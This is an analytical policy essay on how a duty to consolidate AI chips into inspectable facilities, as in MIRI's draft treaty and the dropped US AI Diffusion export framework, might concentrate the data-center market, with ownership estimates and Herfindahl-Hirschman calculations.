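# Mandatory AI chip consolidation and market concentration among data-center operators

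## What chip consolidation means and who owns AI chips today

Chip consolidation is a legal duty to keep advanced AI chips in registered facilities that inspectors can enter. No government has imposed one. Proposals to limit or halt the development of more powerful AI systems include it because such limits are hard to enforce unless someone can check that nobody is secretly training a forbidden system. One detailed version, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, would apply to clusters with as little capacity as 16 high-end chips.

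The duty would also affect the computing market. A handful of technology companies already own most of the world's AI chips, and smaller owners that cannot afford to meet the standard for registered facilities may end up renting from those companies, on terms the companies set. How likely that is depends partly on the rule and partly on the market, which is already changing fast.

### Chips, clusters and data centers

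An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw video-game images but which also suit the arithmetic behind AI. The OECD study *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites estimates that put Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI above 80%. Google, Amazon and a few other large firms also design their own chips. Google's are called TPUs.

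A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work together. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data continuously, so the network is as essential as the chips. A data center is the building that houses the machines, along with their power supply and cooling. One building can house clusters for many owners, and a small cluster needs only a server room on a campus.

The OECD study sorts the organizations that run AI computing into three kinds. Governments fund some facilities, usually for academic or military use. Companies build private clusters for their own use and sometimes rent them out. Public clouds rent computing over a network to, in principle, anyone who pays. The largest cloud and data-center companies are called hyperscalers. The OECD study limits the term to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while other counts add Meta and Oracle. The smaller clouds include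 specialists in AI chips, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda.

The general case for regulating AI through its hardware goes back to a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the industry's supply chain, repeats their four reasons: outsiders can detect computing hardware, suppliers can withhold it, anyone can count it, and very few firms make it. Inspectors can only check chips they can find, so the first reason holds best while the chips sit in large, known buildings and weakens once they have passed through a few resellers.

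Estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, as one would expect when nobody knows where the chips are. By contrast, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has been accused of having tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. An accuser could make that claim because there were specific buildings to check. Consolidation would extend that kind of check to every owner.

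Most smuggled AI chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. For that reason, a regulator might prefer a few large, familiar operators even if small ones could easily afford to comply.

### Ownership, operation and access

A consolidation rule could concentrate three different things: ownership of the chips, operation of the buildings and machines, and control over who may use the computing power, at what price and on what terms. Hyperscalers usually have all three, so the distinctions are easy to miss.

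A hypothetical university buys 200 AI chips with a research grant, finds that its campus lacks the power to run them, and puts them in a cloud company's building, an arrangement called colocation. The university still owns the chips, but the cloud company now operates them. Control over access depends on the contract. If the university's staff can log in remotely and allocate computing time as they see fit, they control access much as before. If the company may suspend the service, refuse a particular user or double the fee at renewal, it has gained part of that control.

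In practice, a data center's owner, the owner of its chips and the user of those chips can be different companies. Oracle leases its data centers and spends the vast majority of its capital on computing equipment, according to its remarks to investors, which Epoch AI cites. At its largest project of 2025, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle installed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, mainly for OpenAI. The AI arm of SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists its user as Anthropic, a competing developer of AI models.

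Worldwide figures are available on who operates data centers, but they cover all data centers, not only those with AI chips. Synergy Research Group, which sells market data on the cloud industry, reports in *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* that hyperscale companies had 48% of world capacity at the end of 2025, a little over 40% of it in leased buildings. Colocation firms other than the hyperscalers had 20%, and on-premise facilities, where organizations keep machines in their own buildings, had 32%. The on-premise share was 56% in 2018, and Synergy expects it to fall to 19% by 2031, with hyperscalers at 67%.

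The share of machines housed in other people's buildings is already rising by about two percentage points a year. A consolidation rule would speed this up and make it compulsory. It would affect operation directly, by dictating where chips may be housed, but ownership and access only indirectly. A regulator who watched only ownership could miss its effect altogether.

### Who owns the chips

The best public estimate, from Epoch AI, is that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and its own TPUs make up almost 4 million of those. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

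Ownership of AI chips looks quite different from their use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the largest user among the AI developers but owns very little hardware. The table compares Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Company | Capacity owned | Capacity its AI developers used |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5,000,000 | 1,583,000 (Google DeepMind) |
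| CoreWeave | about 852,000 | rents its capacity out |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | about 550,000 | 615,000 |
| OpenAI | very little | 1,743,000 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1,190,000 |

Two of the most important AI developers already rent computing capacity on a very large scale, and renting has not kept them small. But a customer that rents more than a million chips' worth of capacity has bargaining power that a chemistry department lacks, so the developers' success is poor evidence of what renting would mean for the department.

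The 71% is an estimate, because nobody has taken a census of AI chips. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that chip sellers report, then divides the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending figures. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gave the same five firms "about two-thirds" of the total, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, though both versions show it rising. The unit is also rough, because it converts between chips by their peak speed on one type of low-precision arithmetic, and actual performance depends on the job.

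Ownership data are thinnest for the owners a consolidation rule would burden most. The five hyperscalers own only around 60% of the world's Nvidia capacity. Their share of all AI chip capacity is higher because Epoch AI counts Google and Amazon as the owners of all their in-house chips. After the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, roughly a quarter of Nvidia capacity remains, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of it. Dozens of neoclouds may own most of that remainder. It also includes Tesla, which had 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, and presumably universities and ordinary companies with their own clusters.

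The series also stops at the end of 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. The same five companies spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) in the industry newsletter Understanding AI. But in the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's sales grew fastest among other customers, and the five companies' share of its data-center revenue fell to slightly over half.

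### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually measure market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold a market, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The recipe is to take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms far more weight than small ones. Suppose four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm closes, the change in the index depends mostly on where its customers go. If they all go to the largest firm, the shares become 50%, 30% and 20% and the index rises to 3,800. If they spread evenly over the three remaining firms, it rises to only about 3,530.

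In their 2023 guidelines, US competition agencies lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Akimitsu scores the cloud market at 1,410, which looks fairly open by that standard. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a finished AI chip, scores 8,100 because one Taiwanese company does about 90% of it.

The 1,410 is the sum of the squared market shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave them 29%, 20% and 13% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, and 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410. Akimitsu's method counts only the firms that a source names with their own shares, but leaving out the rest changes the total little. The newest shares, for the third quarter of 2026, are Synergy figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud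 Market Share Q3*. Amazon has 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, and their squares add up to 1,293. Adding Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3%, three firms at 2% each and a dozen at about 1% each raises the total to only 1,358.

The score is limited because it measures revenue from renting out computing of all kinds. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that AI services make up only about a third of that revenue. Meta has no cloud business, so it scores nothing despite being one of the largest owners of AI chips. The TPUs that Google uses for its own search engine and models earn no cloud revenue either. Anthropic is listed with 2% of the cloud market but owns hardly any of the machines. Akimitsu fairly labels the figure a proxy for capacity.

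Epoch AI's numbers allow a rough concentration index for AI chip ownership. Google's 25% share contributes 25², or 625. The other four hyperscalers hold the remaining 46 points of the five firms' 71%. The five together score about 1,150 if those four have equal shares, and about 1,690 if the split is as uneven as it can be with Google still the largest. All other owners would add a few dozen points at most, since the largest of them, CoreWeave, has only about 4%. AI chip ownership therefore very probably falls below the official threshold for a highly concentrated market, even though five companies hold more than two-thirds of the chips. But the index is a worldwide average, and Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a broad figure need not match any market in which customers actually choose. A laboratory that needs a few thousand linked chips in its own country next month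 may have only two or three sellers to choose from.

Measuring consolidation also requires separate indexes for ownership, operation and access. If fifty universities each own 2% of a country's research computing and run it themselves, the index is 50 × 2² = 200 for both ownership and operation. If a rule then moves all the machines into the buildings of two companies, half to each, the index for ownership stays at 200, but the index for operation rises to 5,000. The index for access can't be calculated from these figures because it depends on the terms of fifty contracts.

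### The claim under test

The argument that consolidation would favor the largest companies has four steps. Compliance carries large fixed costs, which do not grow with the size of the operator. Small operators cannot afford these costs, so they leave the market or become tenants in someone else's facility. The remaining operators then control access.

Suppose, to illustrate the first link, that guards, audits, secure rooms and paperwork cost every registered facility $2 million a year, whatever its size. An operator with a million chips would pay $2 a chip, and one with a thousand would pay $2,000. An H100 earns about $14,000 a year if it rents for $2 an hour and is busy 80% of the time, as Epoch AI assumed when it checked its estimates of CoreWeave's fleet against the company's revenue. The small operator would therefore lose a seventh of its income per chip, and the large one almost nothing.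 Large buyers already have an advantage, since hyperscalers seem to pay 5 to 10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do. But if the rule mainly required a tamper-proof seal on every chip, the cost would grow with the number of chips, both operators would pay about the same for each, and the first link would fail.

Mandatory consolidation might also fail to concentrate the market. A small operator might pass the cost on to its customers, win a subsidy, or fall below the size at which the rule applies. Operators that give up their own facilities could move to a colocation company instead of a hyperscaler. Synergy tracks over 320 colocation companies, and one of them could spread the cost of a single registered building over many small tenants who keep their own chips. The rule would then enrich colocation companies, and hyperscalers would gain much less. Even if only a few operators remained,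 they might compete hard for tenants. The closest evidence on that is how cloud companies treat their customers today.

New companies can still enter the cloud market. SpaceX began selling cloud services in 2026 and had about 3% of the market by the third quarter, and nine neoclouds ranked among the forty largest cloud providers in Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). A rule that kept newcomers out would do real damage to competition. But Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that "there will be consolidation", by which he meant ordinary mergers and failures. If small clouds disappeared in the years after a chip rule took effect, some of them would have disappeared without it. Anyone blaming the rule would have to show that it made small clouds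 disappear faster or changed which ones disappeared.

Nobody has tried chip consolidation, so the evidence has to come from similar policies. US export rules make it easier for some approved operators to obtain chips. Cloud companies need a security approval before they can sell to the US government. Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens must register and admit inspectors. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators pushed much of derivatives trading through a small number of registered clearing houses. Five questions make these cases comparable with each other and with the chain.

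1. Who had to comply? A rule that catches only the giants cannot drive out small operators, and one with a very low threshold catches people who never thought of themselves as operators at all.
2. What did compliance cost, by size? A single average hides the very thing at issue, which is whether a small party paid more for each chip, laboratory or trade than a large one did.
3. Who left, and who entered? Departures are easier to notice than the firms that never started, so a count of closures alone will understate the effect.
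4. Who decided on access afterwards? Sometimes it was the surviving companies, sometimes the regulator, and sometimes the original owners kept the decision while somebody else ran the premises.
5. What relief did small parties get? Exemptions, grants, shared facilities and longer deadlines can each break the chain, provided that small parties actually managed to use them.

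## The MIRI draft treaty: which owners would have to move their chips

Under most plans for policing AI development, inspectors would go to wherever the chips are. MIRI's draft treaty would also require some owners to move their chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds a duty to consolidate chips only in MIRI's. That draft is the closest thing to a consolidation rule yet written, so this section uses it to examine who would have to comply.

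*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate inspections. The agreement would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training), and inspectors would monitor training runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would rule out training that companies have already done. The paper says that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet and calls its numerical limits best guesses.

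### How low the line lies

The chip rules in Article V apply to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. Governments would have to keep every covered cluster in a facility that they have declared to the Coalition Technical Body and that inspectors can enter. Owners of fewer chips could leave them where they are, as long as they did not pool them, network them or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

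Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly to spare hobbyists, and very few individuals own that much hardware, but some organizations do. According to a footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of the cluster at a single well-funded university lab. A large university may have many such labs.

The limit is also a fixed amount of computing, while chips keep getting faster, so one server of Nvidia's newer B200 chips is a covered cluster. Epoch AI's table of large clusters counts 300,000 B200s as 680,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.27 each, which puts Nvidia's standard eight-chip server at just over 18. The table uses 8-bit speed and the draft defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, but the B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on either measure. The server also costs less than 16 H100s did. Epoch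 AI put the hardware for a planned Oracle cluster of 131,072 B200s at $6.6 billion, which is about $50,000 a chip, or $400,000 for eight.

Some owners could exceed the limit without buying more chips. One of MIRI's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The definition depends on where chips are, regardless of who owns them, so three research groups that each have one server in a shared machine room would together have a covered cluster. They could not then avoid the rule by spreading the servers across campus, because Article V forbids breaking up a cluster to get under the limit.

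The 16-H100 threshold is low because the limit on training is low. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak 8-bit speed would need a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned scale of 10²⁴. A violator with 100 H100s could reach that scale in 117 days, and one with 1,000 could do so in 12. Raising the threshold to spare small owners would therefore make the ban much easier to evade. The threshold might even have to fall. Scher and colleagues consider 8 H100-equivalents, which four B200s would exceed. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If research continued at that pace despite the restrictions they propose, the cluster size worth monitoring would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years.

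Other proposals set higher limits than MIRI's draft on both hardware and training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, for those above 10¹⁸. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 100 and 1,000 chips. Both plans would allow training up to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, which would take 1,000 H100s some 32 years. They would also ban clusters faster than roughly 10,000 H100s in Miotti and colleagues' plan and 100,000 in Aguirre's. Their heaviest burden would therefore fall on the largest companies, whereas MIRI's draft has no ceiling on cluster size and would burden the largest sites least.

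### Who stays, who moves and when

Appendix D of the draft sorts clusters by size. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become a monitored facility without moving its chips if its operator can install tamper-evident equipment and keep intruders out. Otherwise, the chips must go elsewhere. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents must go to a manageable number of secure sites.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, authorities would have to find and monitor clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 by the tenth day, but the appendix does not specify whether those clusters could stay where they are. At the 2025 price, a cluster of this size is worth $30 million to $300 million in H100s. The sites of many smaller clouds probably fall in this range.

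The size bands appear only in the appendix. Article V itself would not stop a government from declaring a university's machine room as a facility, although the accompanying notes say that smaller groups of chips "may" need to move. Another clause bars governments from spreading chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible, and requires them to consolidate further if the Coalition Technical Body asks. A site that keeps its chips in the first consolidation could therefore lose them in a later one. Governments should also try not to house AI chips alongside ordinary computers. A purpose-built AI data center meets that condition easily, but a campus facility with AI servers next to storage and general-purpose machines does not. The draft acknowledges that this separation is not strictly necessary and may cause more trouble than it saves.

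The timetable starts with the largest clusters. The third column below shows how long a cluster at the bottom of each band would take to reach the banned scale of training.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring begins by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Fate of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days | normally stays |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | day 10 | 12 days | not stated |
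| 100 to 1,000 | day 100 | 117 days | moves |
| 16 to 100 | year 2 | 2 years | moves |

The deadlines follow the third column almost exactly, so each cluster would come under observation at about the time it could first have broken the rule. But they conflict with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to locate, register and consolidate every covered cluster. Under Article V, the owner of 50 chips would have about 20 fewer months to find a host and negotiate a contract. An actual treaty would need a single schedule, and the shorter one would be much harder on small owners.

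Owners would keep legal title to their chips and use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. Appendix D describes two kinds of deal for clusters that have to move. The government could buy the chips, or a monitored facility could house them while the owner keeps control. The authors mention cheap electricity as an inducement and suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret. They expect these programs to help most with clusters of about 100 chips or fewer. In the United States, the government could also take the chips by eminent domain, which the Constitution allows for public use if the owner is compensated.

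The appendix gives no amounts for the government purchases, the hosting deal or the cheap electricity, and these details matter for the market. An owner who sells to the government leaves the market. An owner who takes the hosting deal becomes a tenant, and if the cheap electricity goes to the facility, the tenant benefits only if the host passes on the saving. The draft also doesn't estimate the cost of the cameras, guards and network limits that a site would need, so there is no way to tell how much of that cost would be fixed. The first step of the argument that consolidation would concentrate the market depends on that share.

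### How many owners, and how many chips

A rule could displace most owners and still move few chips, so the two shares need separate estimates.

Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very large clusters and many small ones, and use it to show that most chips would come under monitoring quickly even though most clusters would not. They fitted the curve to the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which includes a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the minimum for systems that opened after 2024 is 1,000 H100s. The data for recent years therefore stop exactly where the duty to move begins, and any figure for smaller clusters is an extrapolation.

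A different rough estimate can start from counts of buildings. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, in figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 megawatts. Those power levels correspond to about 10,000 and 100 H100s. In a Pareto distribution, the number of clusters larger than some size x is proportional to x^−α, so two counts are enough to fix the exponent α. The midpoints are 830 and 20,000:

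α = log(20,000 ÷ 830) ÷ log(10,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.7

Let the smallest covered cluster have 16 H100-equivalents and the largest 200,000, roughly the size of the leading system in March 2025. About 95% of covered clusters then have fewer than 1,000. Their share of the chips is much smaller (the exponent 0.3 is 1 − α):

(1,000^0.3 − 16^0.3) ÷ (200,000^0.3 − 16^0.3) = (7.9 − 2.3) ÷ (38.9 − 2.3) ≈ 15%

The share drops to 9% if the largest cluster is one million, a size that several planned sites in Epoch AI's table exceed. The low and high ends of the two building counts give a wider range of exponents. The next table shows the results with the largest cluster at 200,000.

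| Exponent α | Share of covered clusters below 1,000 | Share of chips in them | Share of chips in clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 85% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 15% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 42% | 25% |

The great majority of covered clusters would have to move under any of these assumptions, so that result is fairly solid. The share of owners affected is probably higher still, since a hyperscaler has many large clusters but counts as one owner. The estimated share of chips is far too imprecise to use by itself.

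Ownership data narrow it from above. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Chinese companies, whose chips would presumably move to sites in China, owned just over 5%. That leaves about 24%. CoreWeave has 4% and SpaceX about 3%, and both can run sites large enough to stay put. The remaining 17% belongs to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten arrive at the same share from the same source, with 3.36 million of 20.2 million chips in the hands of "other" owners. (They call the units chips, but the proportions match Epoch AI's shares of computing capacity, so the units are probably H100-equivalents.)

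If all of those chips moved into hyperscalers' buildings, the hyperscalers' share of hosted chips would rise from 71% to 88%, the most that relocation alone could raise it. Small clusters that the hyperscalers own don't affect this limit, because moving them to a larger site of the same company wouldn't change its share. If the 17-point increase were spread evenly over the five companies, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for hosting would rise by about 540 points, from between 1,150 and 1,690 to between 1,700 and 2,230. The upper part of that range is above 1,800, the official threshold for a highly concentrated market.

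The likely effect is much smaller. The 17% includes Tesla, which holds more than half a point, and many smaller clouds, some of which have sites well above 10,000 chips. If these owners' chips were spread over cluster sizes in the same way as everyone else's, only 15% of the 17 points, or less than 3 points, would be in clusters below 1,000 chips. Their clusters are surely smaller than average, so the true figure is higher, but it is unlikely to be near 17. Including clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips would more than double the effect, to about 6 points on the same assumption. A treaty's rule for clusters of that size could therefore affect the market more than its rule for the smallest owners. Some of the chips would also go to colocation companies instead of hyperscalers.

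The calculation has several weak points:

- The counts from 2023 cover data centers of every kind. AI chips are more concentrated than ordinary servers, so the estimate probably exaggerates the small end. With 20 million H100-equivalents in total, an exponent of 0.7 implies about 9,000 AI clusters above 100 chips. That would be between a third and nine-tenths of all the data centers of that size that Pilz and Heim counted, which is hard to believe.
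- The data on large clusters are thin too. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and owners tend to publicize only their biggest systems. Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset in favor of one on whole data centers.
- Ownership stands in for hosting, and they differ. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller clouds, so some chips in the "other" group already serve a hyperscaler's customers from someone else's building.
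- The cap describes a single move of existing chips. It leaves out owners who sell up, and buyers who would have set up a cluster of their own but decide to rent. With stocks growing as fast as they are, chips bought after the treaty would soon outnumber those that moved.

The last of these could push the effect well past the cap, although the draft would also slow the growth. Under Article VI, the coalition's governing council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, allowing for replacements and modest expansion. The article has no rule for dividing a limited supply among buyers. If manufacturers decided who got the chips, they would have a strong incentive to serve their largest customers first.

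The displaced chips would also need somewhere to go. Three percentage points of world capacity is about 600,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio used above, they would draw around 600 megawatts, twice as much as the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitored facilities might need to expand before they could hold all the chips. With a 120-day deadline, any host with spare power could charge almost any price.

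### Why inspectors would want fewer sites

Inspectors have good reasons to want few sites, and the first is the number they would otherwise have to cover. Initially, verification would need people with continuing physical access to the chips, because today's chips cannot securely report what they are doing. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The world has about as many data centers above 10 megawatts, or somewhat more, so an inspectorate for them is plausible. But the treaty would cover more than 30,000 AI clusters by the estimate above. Even if that is several times too high, nobody has ever run an inspection system with permanent access on that scale.

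Small sites are also the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of software that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, including a small university cluster. A site with 10,000 H100s has large cooling towers or chiller plants that look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-meter shipping container. Consolidation does not solve this, since someone hiding 100 chips will not declare them. But inspectors who find a covered cluster outside a declared facility need not work out what it was computing, because its location is already a violation.

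If monitoring cannot show that the chips in a facility are obeying the rules, the operator can cut the power to all of them from one point, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as the reliable last resort. Scher and colleagues add that governments could more easily disable consolidated chips if a state broke the agreement, which might deter states from breaking it. They also worry about breakout, a rush to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene.

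These reasons all favor fewer buildings, but the argument for fewer companies is separate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that centralizing chips early would help a later treaty because fewer countries and data-center operators would have to take part. They suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for owners with few chips, such as universities and start-ups, who place them in large data centers. Governments could also offer these institutions cheap computing through a shared facility so that they wouldn't need their own chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of the National AI Research Resource, a US program to give researchers access to computing.

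This earlier version is voluntary, so a lab that prefers its own server room could turn the money down. It would still send small owners toward large data centers, before any treaty existed. A shared public facility would affect the market differently from a subsidy for moving into a hyperscaler's building, though both would suit inspectors equally well.

With fewer companies, inspectors have fewer contracts to negotiate and fewer staffs to train, and a large operator with a reputation to protect may be more careful. But a regulator's threat to shut down a large operator is less credible than a threat to close a small one, which would get little public notice. Powering down a company that hosts a quarter of a country's chips would stop the work of thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

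The duty to move might also outlast the reasons for it. Scher and colleagues say that centralization might not be necessary if inspectors had another way to monitor chips. Drawing on an earlier estimate, they think chips with good enough built-in security are two to five years of development away, and that retrofitting existing chips could take one to two years if authorities knew where they were. After that, owners could in principle move their chips back to their own sites. Article V doesn't provide for this, and by then many owners would have given up the power supply, cooling and technicians needed to run them.

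### Control over access, and the charge of authoritarianism

Under the draft, owners would keep title to their chips, but whoever runs the monitored facility would operate them. Several parties would control access. The coalition would decide which uses are allowed, and a facility would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The host would set the fee, the hours when the owner's technicians could enter, and the conditions for ending the contract. The owner could choose among the permitted uses for as long as the contract lasted.

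Scher and colleagues do not consider consolidation overly onerous, because remote use is already common in cloud computing. The comparison is fair for daily work, since a researcher may not notice that a machine is 300 miles away. But a cloud customer has usually chosen to rent, and can threaten to buy its own hardware if the terms get worse. Under the draft, an owner with more than 16 H100-equivalents would lose that alternative and could only threaten to change hosts. Changing hosts would require 14 days' notice and the Coalition Technical Body's approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Transfers within the coalition would have a presumption of approval, so these requirements would be more a nuisance than a barrier, and would matter much less than the number of available hosts.

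The authors also respond to concerns about the concentration of power in general. They concede that centralized AI infrastructure, monitored training and the tracking of researchers could all serve an authoritarian government, but argue that carrying on as now is far more dangerous. In their view, a private company would probably build the first superintelligence, and if the system did what its makers wanted, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in history. They argue that a treaty would give the world time to set up better institutions, and propose to limit the new government powers through multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency.

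This reply is strong for someone who accepts its premises, and part of it applies to the market too. A less competitive cloud market is a minor harm compared with human extinction, or permanent rule by whoever owns the first superintelligence. But the harm may be avoidable, and the reply gives no reason to think otherwise. It addresses only the power of governments under the treaty and the power of a company with superintelligence, and a data-center operator with captive tenants has neither. The safeguards would not reach such an operator, because a narrowly drawn inspection law binds the inspectors and does not affect the fee a host charges a chemistry department for rack space. The plan's listed drawbacks include costs to industry and financial markets, but not concentration among data-center operators.

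The treaty's goal does not require market concentration among data-center operators. Inspectors need a limited number of secure buildings, and it matters little to them whether Amazon, a colocation company, a group of universities or a government agency runs each one. A treaty could let owners choose their host, require hosts to offer every tenant the same terms, and pay for some public facilities. Article V has no such rules. It would give national governments 120 days to choose the sites, and the hyperscalers already have data centers that meet the standard.

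## US export rules that give approved operators easier access to chips

No government has ordered chip owners to move their hardware, but a US rule would have reserved most large foreign chip holdings for operators the government had vetted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, released the rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for some buyers. How much a buyer could get would have depended on the size of its order, the country of its headquarters and whether the US government had approved it as an operator.

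The framework was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries. BIS dropped it in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements applied. It is therefore useful evidence of how a government might design such a system and how companies would react, but not of which operators would have survived. It also covered only exports, so a university in Ohio could have kept its cluster there without reporting it.

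### What a buyer could get without approval

The framework divided the world into three tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI laws, lists the United States and 18 allies in the top tier, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in the top tier could install unlimited chips there after a one-time certification. China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none. All other countries, including Switzerland, Poland, India and Yemen, were in a middle tier with limits.

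BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate an H100's TPP as 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831. Dividing a limit by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

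| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| No license needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,699 |
| Ordinary license | 790 million per country through 2027, shared by its buyers | 49,901 |
| Approval for one country | 5.06 billion per company by 2027 | about 320,000 |
| Approval for all countries outside the embargo | 7% of the company's own chips in any one country | depends on the company |

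Small buyers got relief through a generous license-free allowance. *Data Centers, AI Rules, Chip Limits and OpenAI Talks Policy*, from the news site PYMNTS, describes these buyers as typically universities and research organizations. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, a buyer could have spent about $42 million a year without a license. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. All the subsidiaries of a parent company shared one allowance.

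The framework's allowance of 1,699 H100s is over a hundred times the limit of 16 in MIRI's draft treaty, and it would have renewed every year. The allowance could be higher because the framework targeted models trained on more than about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the scale that MIRI's draft would ban. At half their peak speed, 1,699 H100s would need almost two years to perform that many operations.

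Like MIRI's limit, however, the exemption was a fixed amount of computing, so it would have covered fewer chips as chips got faster. CSIS puts it at about 740 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 450 of the newer GB300s. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, had seen a draft before the release, and in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) he called the low-volume exemption almost meaningless. That was a fair complaint from a company that sells cloud services around the world, but the exemption would have been useful to a small buyer such as a physics department.

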